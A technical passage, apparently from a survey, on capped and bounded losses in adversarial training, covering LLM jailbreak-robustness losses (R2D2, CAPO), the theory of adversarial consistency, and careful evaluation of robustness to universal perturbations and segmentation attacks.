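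A cut-off of this kind reduces the gradient where the model already gives the safe answer. It therefore avoids the drawback of capping the cross-entropy training loss for images, which is that the cap removes the gradient where the model is wrong. The attacker's cap is similar to the cut-off because it takes effect only once the attack has gone far enough on an input.

R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, uses an away loss of $-\log(1-f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta))$, which can't fall below zero. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this loss and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. They don't explain why, but the gradient may have been too small. An answer of 20 words, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-6}$. If the loss uses the probability of the whole answer, its gradient is about a million times smaller than that of the unbounded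 away loss, even though the model may be close to giving the harmful answer.

Xhonneux and colleagues also propose a loss with a finite best value, called CAPO. Let $h$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the safe answer's probability and the harmful answer's, minus the same quantity for the original model on the unperturbed prompt. CAPO minimises

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $h=5$ and rises as $h$ increases further. Label smoothing has a similar effect on the gap between logits. CAPO needs no ordinary conversations in training, because the comparison with the original model discourages the trained model from refusing everything.

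Both methods made the five tested models much more robust to jailbreaks, and the trained models refused far fewer harmless requests than the R2D2 model did. Xhonneux and colleagues did not compare training with and without the cut-offs, so it is unknown how much the cut-offs contributed. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives some evidence that the level of the cut-offs matters. Cut-offs of 0.5 for the toward loss and −5.0 for the away loss made the models less useful, so Fu and Wang relaxed them to 1.0 and −3.0, which lets the model stop lowering each loss earlier.

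## What theory says about bounded losses

Theorists set aside practical problems such as weak gradients and wrong labels, and ask whether a model that reaches the lowest possible loss under attack also has the lowest possible error rate under attack. They call a loss adversarially consistent if this holds for every data distribution. No convex loss, including cross-entropy with two classes, is adversarially consistent, but some but not all bounded losses are.

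### Adversarial consistency

Most of the results are for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The model computes one score $f(x)$ and predicts $+1$ if the score is positive. The score corresponds to the difference between two logits, so $a = y f(x)$ is the margin. A loss is then a function $\phi(a)$, and cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-a})$. In this notation, the adversarial risk $\rho_{adv}$ is

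$$R_\phi^\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(y f(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

and the error rate under attack, $R^\varepsilon(f)$, is the same expression with the 0-1 loss in place of $\phi$. The loss $\phi$ is adversarially consistent if every sequence of models that drives $R_\phi^\varepsilon$ to its minimum also drives $R^\varepsilon$ to its minimum. Both minima are over all functions (strictly, all measurable ones), not just those that some network can represent.

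The losses $\phi$ considered here never increase as the margin grows, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also maximizes every such $\phi$. With two classes and a separate perturbation for each input, a cap on the attack loss therefore affects only which perturbation the attacker picks among those that reach the cap, so adversarial consistency is in effect a property of the training loss.

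### The midpoint condition

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found a simple test. They assume that $\phi$ is continuous, never negative and never increasing, and that it tends to zero as the margin grows. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$\inf_{a}\;\frac{\phi(a)+\phi(-a)}{2} \;<\; \phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely. The right side is the loss on that input when the model gives it a score of zero. The condition therefore requires some nonzero score to give a strictly lower average loss than a score of zero does.

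A convex loss can't meet this condition. By the definition of convexity, for every $a$,

$$\frac{\phi(a)+\phi(-a)}{2} \;\ge\; \phi\Big(\frac{a+(-a)}{2}\Big) = \phi(0),$$

and $a=0$ gives equality, so the infimum is exactly $\phi(0)$.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, had already shown that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. An example adapted from their work shows what goes wrong. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and the attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. The lowest possible error rate is 50%, which a model achieves by always giving the same answer. A model that gives the centre of the ball a score of 0.01 and every other point a score of −0.01 is always wrong, because the attacker moves each negative example to the centre and each positive example away from it. Yet its worst-case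 logistic loss is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the error rate stays at 100%.

The midpoint condition rules this out because it keeps the best scores a fixed distance away from zero. Here is how five losses fare:

| Loss | Formula | $\phi(0)$ | Infimum of the average | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
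| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-a})$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Hinge | $\max(1-a,\,0)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{a})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, $\tau=1$ | $1/(1+e^{a-\tau})$ | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | $\min(1,\,\max(1-a/\rho,\,0))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

A bounded loss is not necessarily consistent. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, but it is not consistent because its values at $a$ and $-a$ always add up to 1. On an input with evenly split labels, every score, including zero, therefore gives the same average loss. Shifting the loss by any positive $\tau$ fixes this by raising its value at zero above one half. The ρ-margin loss falls linearly from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of $\rho$. On an evenly split input, its average is lowest when the score is at least $\rho$ away from zero.

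### Capped cross-entropy and other bounded losses

Frank and Niles-Weed don't discuss a capped logistic loss, so the result below is a calculation from their theorem and not a published finding. The loss is

$$\phi(a) = \min\big(\log(1+e^{-a}),\;\kappa\big), \qquad \kappa>0.$$

It satisfies their assumptions, since it is continuous, never negative and never increasing, and tends to zero as $a$ grows.

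Suppose first that $\kappa \ge \log 2$, so that $\phi(0)=\log 2$. If neither $a$ nor $-a$ reaches the cap, the average is that of the ordinary logistic loss, which is at least $\log 2$ by convexity. If $-a$ reaches the cap, the average is

$$\frac{\kappa+\log(1+e^{-a})}{2},$$

which falls towards $\kappa/2$ as $a$ grows. The condition therefore holds exactly when $\kappa/2 < \log 2$, or $\kappa < 2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. If the cap is below $\log 2$, then $\phi(0)=\kappa$ and the average again tends to $\kappa/2$, so the condition holds as well.

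The lowest cap used in practice on the attack loss, 1.61, is above this limit of 1.39, but the theorem doesn't rule out those caps because they were used for attacks and with more than two classes. The limit is strict for a training loss. A cap of 1.39 takes effect when the probability of the true class falls to 0.25, so a consistent capped loss has no gradient on any input where that probability is 0.25 or less, even though errors on such inputs seem to matter a great deal for robustness.

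The same theorem determines which of several smooth bounded losses fail. With two classes, $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, so changing the sign of $a$ changes $p_y$ to $1-p_y$. If a loss is a convex function of $p_y$, its average over $p_y$ and $1-p_y$ is at least its value at one half, which is $\phi(0)$, and the loss fails. The Jensen-Shannon divergence therefore fails, as does the Tsallis loss for any $q$ from 0 up to 1, including $q=0$, which gives the sigmoid loss $1-p_y$. The Tsallis loss with $q=-1$, which is $(1-p_y^2)/2$, passes because its value at one half is 0.375, while the average falls towards 0.25 as $a$ grows.

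### Data on which cross-entropy is still consistent

A loss is inconsistent if it fails for even one distribution, and the ball with identical classes is an unusual one. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, showed when the failure occurs for data that have a probability density. An adversarial Bayes classifier is a classifier with the lowest possible error rate under attack, and there may be more than one. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the regions where two of them predict $+1$. Frank treats the two as equivalent if every region that contains the overlap of $A_1$ and $A_2$ and lies within their union also gives an adversarial Bayes classifier. A loss that fails the midpoint condition is consistent for the given data if and only if all the adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent.

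Two bell curves on a line illustrate the result. If the classes have the same variance and different means, convex losses such as the logistic loss are consistent as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means. Beyond that point, no model does better than one that gives the same answer everywhere. "Always $+1$" and "always $-1$" are equally good, but they aren't equivalent, because most mixtures of the two are worse. If the curves share a mean and differ in variance, these losses are consistent for every $\varepsilon$. Frank leaves open for which realistic distributions these losses are consistent.

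Cross-entropy is also safe when some classifier makes no errors under attack, for instance because the two classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The inconsistency matters when the attacker can make the classes overlap, which could happen with large perturbations or ambiguous images but may be rare with small perturbations of clear photographs.

### From consistency to error bounds

Consistency describes a limit, and training always stops short of it. A surrogate risk bound says how far the error rate can be from its minimum when the loss is a given distance from its own. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove

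$$R^\varepsilon(f) - R^\varepsilon_* \;\le\; R^\varepsilon_{\phi_\rho}(f) - R^\varepsilon_{\phi_\rho,*},$$

where the star marks the lowest possible value. If the worst-case loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the error rate under attack is within 2 percentage points of its own. The proof is short: the two minima are equal, and the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, extends this to every adversarially consistent loss. The right-hand side is then multiplied by

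$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2)},$$

where $C^*_\phi(1/2)$ is the infimum in the midpoint condition. A loss that only just passes has a tiny denominator, and so a weak guarantee. For the capped logistic loss with $\kappa$ between $\log 2$ and $2\log 2$, the denominator is $\log 2 - \kappa/2$:

| Cap | Denominator | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.347 | 7.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.193 | 13.6 |
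| 1.30 | 0.043 | 61 |
| 1.38 | 0.003 | 830 |

With a cap of 1.38, the loss would have to be within about 0.00002 of its minimum to guarantee an error rate within 2 percentage points of the best. Frank notes that the factor $(3+\sqrt5)/2$ may be larger than necessary. For the ρ-margin loss, the general formula gives a multiplier of 5.2, while the direct proof gives 1.

The 2025 paper also covers losses that fail the midpoint condition, but its bounds for them depend on the data. When the lowest possible error rate under attack is zero, a model's error rate under attack is at most its worst-case loss divided by $\phi(0)$. For cross-entropy, the divisor is $\log 2$, as in ordinary training.

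A second bound allows for noisy labels. It applies if, after the best possible attack, the probability of each label still differs from one half by at least $\alpha$ at every input. In the multiplier, the lowest average loss on an input whose labels have probabilities $1/2-\alpha$ and $1/2+\alpha$ then replaces the infimum $C^*_\phi(1/2)$. In one of Frank's examples, the classes occupy two separate intervals and a quarter of the labels in each are wrong, so $\alpha$ is one quarter. The multiplier for the logistic loss is then 20.

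If the probabilities come arbitrarily close to one half, Frank's bound depends on how much of the attacked data lies near that value. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart, the share of attacked data within $z$ of one half is at most $32z$ when $\varepsilon=0.25$ and at most $160z$ when $\varepsilon=0.45$. The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows and disappears at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where consistency fails.

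### Results that seem to conflict

In an earlier preprint, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) stated that for data with a density, any loss that is consistent in ordinary training is also adversarially consistent, which would have included the logistic and sigmoid losses. They withdrew the preprint in May 2023 because of an error in this theorem, and the two bell curves with a large $\varepsilon$ are a counterexample to it.

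The withdrawal notice doesn't explain the error, but the 2023 proof suggests which step is hard. It shows that the models must come close to the best score at almost every attacked input, and that the attack remains the strongest one when the 0-1 loss replaces $\phi$. The 2022 argument used only the first of these conditions, but the second can fail when scores shrink towards zero, because a tiny change in the score then flips the prediction.

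Negative results for linear classifiers still hold, even for the ρ-margin loss. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1, with or without a maximum over perturbations. This doesn't contradict the midpoint condition, which compares all possible functions. A linear classifier can't choose its score at each input separately, so lowering the loss at one input may raise it at another, and the linear classifier with the lowest loss may not have the lowest error rate.

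They illustrated this with noisily labelled points around a circle. The best linear classifier had an error rate of 50.0% under attack, while the classifiers that minimised the hinge, logistic and bounded ramp losses all had about 52.6%. Bounding the loss made no difference, though all three classifiers were only about 2.6 percentage points worse than the best one. They minimised the losses on unperturbed points, so the experiment did not test adversarial training.

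Another of their examples shows that the scale of a bounded loss matters as well as its shape. In this example, a linear classifier could withstand every attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$, and training with a ρ-margin loss with a suitable $\rho$ produced such a classifier. The ordinary ramp loss gave an error rate of 7.8%, slightly worse than the 7.0% of the unbounded hinge loss. The points lay only 0.109 from the best boundary, and a classifier whose weight vector has a fixed length can't enlarge its scores to suit a wider ramp.

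Part of the confusion came from a weaker property called calibration, which checks a loss at one input at a time. In ordinary classification, calibration implies consistency when the classifier can be any function. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) originally claimed the same implication for linear classifiers under attack. They removed the claim in a corrigendum after Awasthi and colleagues showed that it was false.

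### Lower bounds for many classes

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) covers any number of classes, but it bounds how low the worst-case loss can go and doesn't address whether a low loss implies few errors. Suppose that an attacker can turn a cat picture and a dog picture into the same image. The model must give both the same probabilities, so its average cross-entropy on the two is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however large the network. The paper uses $1-p_y$ as the 0-1 loss for models that output probabilities, and the average of this loss on the two pictures is at least 0.5. Cross-entropy is never smaller than $1-p_y$, so 0.5 is also a lower bound on the average cross-entropy, but a looser one than $\log 2$.

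One method turns the search for the lowest possible loss into a convex optimisation problem, which is finite when the data set is finite. Considering only small groups of classes at a time makes the problem easier to solve and still gives a valid lower bound. Such a bound could show that a model's high training loss is unavoidable on the given data. The method covers cross-entropy, a quadratic loss and a family of power-form losses. It does not cover capped cross-entropy, because it requires the loss to be convex in the predicted probabilities.

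### What the theorems leave out

The midpoint condition assumes that the model can be any function. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* uses smoothed adversarial losses to prove bounds for restricted sets of functions in classification with many classes. According to the paper, the result also depends on how closely the available functions can approach the minimum of the loss. A guarantee for a loss is therefore of limited use without some knowledge of the network.

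The theorems also assume a perfect attack and perfect training. In practice, PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and gradient descent may not find the minimum. The ρ-margin loss has the best theoretical guarantee, but it would be hard to train with because, like a capped loss, it is flat for all negative margins. Cross-entropy is easier to train with but has a weaker guarantee.

The two-class condition doesn't cover problems with three or more classes, where different perturbations can maximise different losses even for a single input, as a counterexample by Robey and colleagues showed.

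A universal perturbation changes the problem more fundamentally, because all inputs share it and the maximum is taken over the average loss instead of over each input's loss separately. The choice of loss then affects which perturbation is worst, even with two classes. The ball example also no longer applies. If every point moves by the same amount, almost none of them lands exactly on the centre, so the model with the tiny scores gives nearly every input the same answer and has the best possible error rate of 50%. So neither the failure of convex losses nor the success of the ρ-margin loss automatically carries over to universal perturbations.

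## Testing whether the change of loss helped

Theory doesn't settle whether a bounded loss helps against universal perturbations, so anyone who caps the attack loss or softens the labels has to measure the effect. Most mistakes in this measurement make a model look more robust than it is.

### Choosing the measure

Many papers on universal perturbations report the fooling ratio, the share of predictions that a perturbation changes. Shafahi and colleagues prefer accuracy under attack, because the fooling ratio also rises when a perturbation turns a wrong prediction into a right one. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 images correctly and a perturbation changes 50 predictions, so the fooling ratio is 50%. Accuracy falls to 20% if all 50 predictions were correct before, but rises to 80% if the perturbation corrects the 30 wrong predictions and makes 20 right ones wrong.

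No sensible attack would correct that many errors, but ImageNet networks make many errors even before an attack. In tests by Shafahi and colleagues, VGG16 had 70.9% accuracy on clean validation images. A loss that leads by a few points in fooling ratio may therefore not lead when the attacks are compared by accuracy. This weakens the comparisons between cross-entropy and the clamped margin that counted changed predictions.

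Accuracy at a fixed perturbation size is uninformative if the size is so small that every model withstands it, or so large that none does. Mummadi and colleagues instead measure the smallest size that causes a 75% error rate. Their binary search starts with the range from 0 to 255 and halves it ten times, which locates the size to within about 0.25. On CIFAR-10, they test each size with a 200-step attack, whose steps shrink as the attack proceeds and add up to four times the size being tested. At a size of 20, the first step is about 2 and the last about 0.013.

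The result is only an upper bound on robustness. A perturbation of size 44 that causes 75% errors proves that the model fails at 44, but a better attack might succeed at 30. A single unlucky run can also inflate the result. If a model fails at 40, the attack should succeed at 127.5 and then at 63.75. If it gets stuck at 63.75, the search never tries a smaller size and reports a robustness above 63.75. Repeating each failed trial from new random starting points makes this less likely.

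The 75% threshold also favours models with high clean accuracy, because errors on clean images count towards it. The CIFAR-10 models of Mummadi and colleagues had clean accuracies from 61.7% to 93.7%, so to reach the threshold the attacker had to add 37 percentage points of error to the least accurate model and 69 to the most accurate. A plot of accuracy against perturbation size, starting from zero, shows the clean accuracy and doesn't depend on one threshold.

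### Attacking with a different loss

Capping the loss or using soft labels can make the loss almost flat in places, and an attack that tries to increase the same loss may stall there. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) built a defence to show how much false robustness this can create. In training, they added large random noise to each image, took one gradient step, clipped the result to the perturbation limit and updated the model with soft labels. As they lowered the true class's share of the label from 1 to 0.25, a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% to about 75%.

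They then attacked such models with guidance from a second model whose gradients are reliable. The guided attack moves the logits of the perturbed image away from those of the clean image and towards the second model's. It also maximises a cross-entropy in which the second model's logits rescale those of the model under attack. The next table compares this attack with PGD on cross-entropy and on the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. All the models were trained with soft labels.

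| Data set and training | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single-step | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10, multi-step | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100, single-step | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, multi-step | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |

Single-step training looks far better than multi-step training under PGD, but it does worse under the guided attack on both data sets. Switching to the margin loss reveals only part of this problem. Universal adversarial training also takes one attack step per weight update, so anyone who adds label smoothing to it should check for the same fault. However, its perturbation carries over from batch to batch and may behave differently.

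Common checks for gradient masking can fail to detect it. Two such checks are whether multi-step attacks beat single-step attacks, and whether attacks with access to the model beat attacks without it. Naseer and colleagues note that earlier defences with soft labels generally passed these checks, yet lost much of their apparent robustness under the guided attack.

### AutoAttack and its margin loss

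*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two of them use APGD, which starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit, halves it when progress slows and resumes from the best point so far. One APGD attack maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a new margin loss and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

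The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$. Its untargeted form is

$$L_{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

For the correctly classified cat picture, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 20 leaves the prediction and the DLR loss unchanged, but cross-entropy drops from 0.41 to about $2\times10^{-9}$, where its gradient can round to zero. A cross-entropy attack can therefore fail merely because the model's logits are large. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero for one CIFAR-10 model, by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

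The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for Atzmon's model, one by Xiao and colleagues, the standard model of Mądry and colleagues, and one trained with feature scattering, a defence that uses soft labels.

| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
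| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Xiao's model, FAB fails completely and the gradient-free attack works best. Across 49 models, the DLR attack was the most reliable. It was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind. The full set of attacks gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein nevertheless call AutoAttack a minimum test, and a defence with an unusual loss should also be tested with attacks designed against it.

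The DLR loss would need a cap in an attack with a shared perturbation. It lies between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction but has no upper limit for a wrong one. If the true class has a logit of 0 and the three highest wrong classes have logits of 5, 4.9 and 4.8, the loss is 5 / (5 − 4.8) = 25. AutoAttack perturbs each image separately, so the missing limit does no harm there, but an attacker averaging the loss over many images could again concentrate on a few of them.

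### Combining attacks on universal perturbations and segmentation

A defence against universal perturbations needs to be tested with its own set of attacks, because AutoAttack measures robustness to perturbations made for single images. A reasonable set would include uncapped cross-entropy, cross-entropy capped at several values, a clamped margin, and the older method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which doesn't maximise a loss. That last method is too weak to use alone. When Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 model trained against universal perturbations, the model kept 93.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% under their gradient attack.

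Results for universal perturbations also have to be combined differently from those in AutoAttack, which counts an image as fooled if any of its attacks succeeds. If two universal perturbations each fool 40% of the images, with no overlap, that rule gives an error rate of 80%, but an attacker who must use one perturbation for every image can cause only 40%. The evaluator should choose the strongest perturbation on the images used to compute it, then report the model's accuracy against it on other images.

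In segmentation, where each image has its own perturbation, the evaluator can choose the best attack for each image. Croce and colleagues do this in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which runs 300 iterations with each of three losses: masked cross-entropy, its balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the worst result on each image. Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) depends on all the images together, so SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU, then goes through the images repeatedly and switches attacks wherever that lowers mIoU further. Five to ten rounds are usually enough.

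On a robust Pascal VOC model with $\varepsilon=8$, the best single attack reduced mIoU to 38.4%, and SEA reduced it to 34.6%. But all of SEA's attacks need gradients, and Croce and colleagues warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of a model with masked gradients.

The strongest attack differs from model to model. Halmosi and colleagues included the SEA losses in their set of ten attacks. For DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, the Jensen-Shannon loss was the strongest single attack on a model trained with PGD. On a model trained with SegPGD, which reweights the loss, the strongest was plain cross-entropy with the Adam optimiser. It left an image-averaged mIoU of 23.1%, compared with 25.1% for Jensen-Shannon. An evaluator who had dropped cross-entropy as obsolete would have missed this attack.

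DDC-AT, a defence for segmentation models that trains on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, shows how misleading a weak test can be. Its models had seemed robust when first published. Croce and colleagues measured the pixel accuracy of a DDC-AT model on Pascal VOC, where it had 92.8% on clean images:

| Perturbation limit | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=2$ | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
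| $\varepsilon=4$ | 6.5% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| $\varepsilon=8$ | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

In a second comparison, they report 0.0% at $\varepsilon=4$ as well, both for DDC-AT and for its baseline, ordinary adversarial training. Any advantage DDC-AT had shown over this baseline therefore held only against weak attacks. Halmosi and colleagues independently confirmed the result on four DDC-AT models, whose accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$ was between 0.00% and 0.04%.

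### Enough images, and separate ones for testing

A universal attack computed from too few images may fail on new ones, which again makes the model look robust. Shafahi and colleagues computed perturbations for Inception-V3 from different numbers of ImageNet images and found that the attack became much stronger once there were more images than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They made 100 passes over the data with 500 images but only 40 with 1,000 or 2,000. The attack therefore processed 50,000 images in total with 500 images and 40,000 with 1,000, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement between those two experiments. Having more images than classes is a sensible minimum for a standard attack, although the gradient aggregation of Liu and colleagues worked fairly well with 500 images.

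The test images must be separate from the training images because a perturbation works better on the images used to compute it. With 5,000 training images, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues reduced InceptionV1's accuracy from 76.9% to 17.2% on the training images, a relative drop of 78%, and from 69.7% to 19.8% on validation images, a relative drop of 72%. For VGG16, the relative drops were 72% and 68%.

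The test set must also be large enough to detect the effect. Mummadi and colleagues computed their CIFAR-10 perturbations from 5,000 images but tested on 512. At an error rate of 75%, 512 images give a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for the full test set of 10,000. These margins cover only the choice of test images, and differences between training runs add further variation.

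### Checking numerical precision

An attack can also fail because its gradients are too small for the computer to handle accurately. Redgrave and Crum (2023) found in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* that processing more images at once weakened standard attacks. They attacked four undefended ImageNet classifiers, giving each image its own perturbation and varying the batch size from 1 to 128. In the worst case, PGD with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length succeeded against InceptionV3 on 94.54% of images processed one at a time, but on 85.47% in batches of 128.

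The cause was the default practice of averaging the loss over the batch, which makes each image's gradient 128 times smaller in a batch of 128. When Redgrave and Crum summed the losses instead, the attacks kept their strength at every batch size. They attribute the weakening to vanishing gradients. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, a gradient of $10^{-6}$ becomes zero when divided by 128. Experiments support this explanation, because at large batch sizes a 16-bit attack on the summed loss often beat a 32-bit attack on the averaged loss.

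In exact arithmetic, averaging would make no difference, since dividing a gradient by 128 changes neither its sign nor its direction. With 32-bit numbers, few gradients should be small enough for the division alone to round them to zero. Another possible cause is the small constant that attack code often adds to a gradient's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. That would fit the finding that the effect was much stronger under the Euclidean limit than when PGD used only signs, but Redgrave and Crum didn't test this explanation.

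An attack that uses signs or normalised gradients can easily sum the capped losses. Training can still minimise the average loss, so the learning rate needs no adjustment. An evaluator can also record the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero, and repeat the attack with 32-bit numbers or with the logits divided by 10. If either change strengthens the attack, the earlier accuracy was partly due to rounding.

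These checks also matter when comparing group sizes. If the code for separate perturbations uses a different batch size or averages differently from the code for shared ones, a difference in precision could be mistaken for an effect of sharing.

### An experiment that would isolate the cap

An experiment could separate the effects of the cap and label smoothing by repeating the CIFAR-10 training of Mummadi and colleagues in 12 conditions, covering every combination of cap on or off, smoothing on or off, and groups of 1, 8 or 64 images. The attack should always use one-hot labels, with soft labels only in the training loss, so that smoothing doesn't shift the cap.

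Every condition should start from the same trained model and have the same number of epochs and attack steps. Compute is then easy to keep equal, because capping the loss adds almost no computation. It takes more discipline to tune the conditions equally. If one gets a search over step sizes, the others should get the same search.

The comparison should be made at equal clean accuracy, which requires several perturbation limits for each condition. Three of Mummadi's models show why:

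| Group size | Training limit $\varepsilon$ | Weight $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 78.5% | 38.9 |
| 64 | 10 | 0.3 | 91.9% | 32.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 91.8% | 30.6 |

With identical settings, separate perturbations appear to give more robustness than shared ones, but clean accuracy is 13 points lower. When clean accuracy is about the same, shared perturbations give slightly more robustness.

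Each condition needs several random seeds because the expected effect is small. If robustness varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 units, the difference between two conditions with five seeds each would have a standard error of 2.5. Only a gain of about 5 units or more would then be clear, and the whole advantage of groups of 64 over separate perturbations was 1.5 to 5.5 units. With four perturbation limits and five seeds, the 12 conditions require 240 training runs. At the reported 189 seconds per epoch and 65 epochs per run, training would take about 34 days on one machine like Mummadi's, not counting evaluation. Testing only groups of 1 and 64 would cut this to 23 days.

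The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The cap helps with groups of 64 but not with single images | Competition for the shared perturbation was limiting the attack, as the argument for capping predicts |
| The cap helps equally at every group size | The benefit has another cause, such as less extreme training examples |
| The cap helps only without smoothing | Smoothing already prevents most extreme errors, so the cap is redundant |
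| Smoothing helps but the cap does not | The soft labels matter, and bounding the attack loss does not |
| The gain disappears under other attack losses | The robustness was false |
| The cap lowers robustness | The training attack probably stops too early, and a higher cap may work better |
| Neither change makes a clear difference | Any effect is too small for this number of seeds, or the attack rarely reached the cap |

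To interpret a null result, the experimenter should record during training how many perturbed images have losses above the cap and how many the model misclassifies. If only 1% of the losses exceed the cap, the experiment has hardly tested capping. If many do, but the capped attack causes no more misclassifications per group than the uncapped one, concentration wasn't limiting the attack. If the capped attack does cause more misclassifications, capping has improved the attack, but training on the better examples hasn't made the model more robust.
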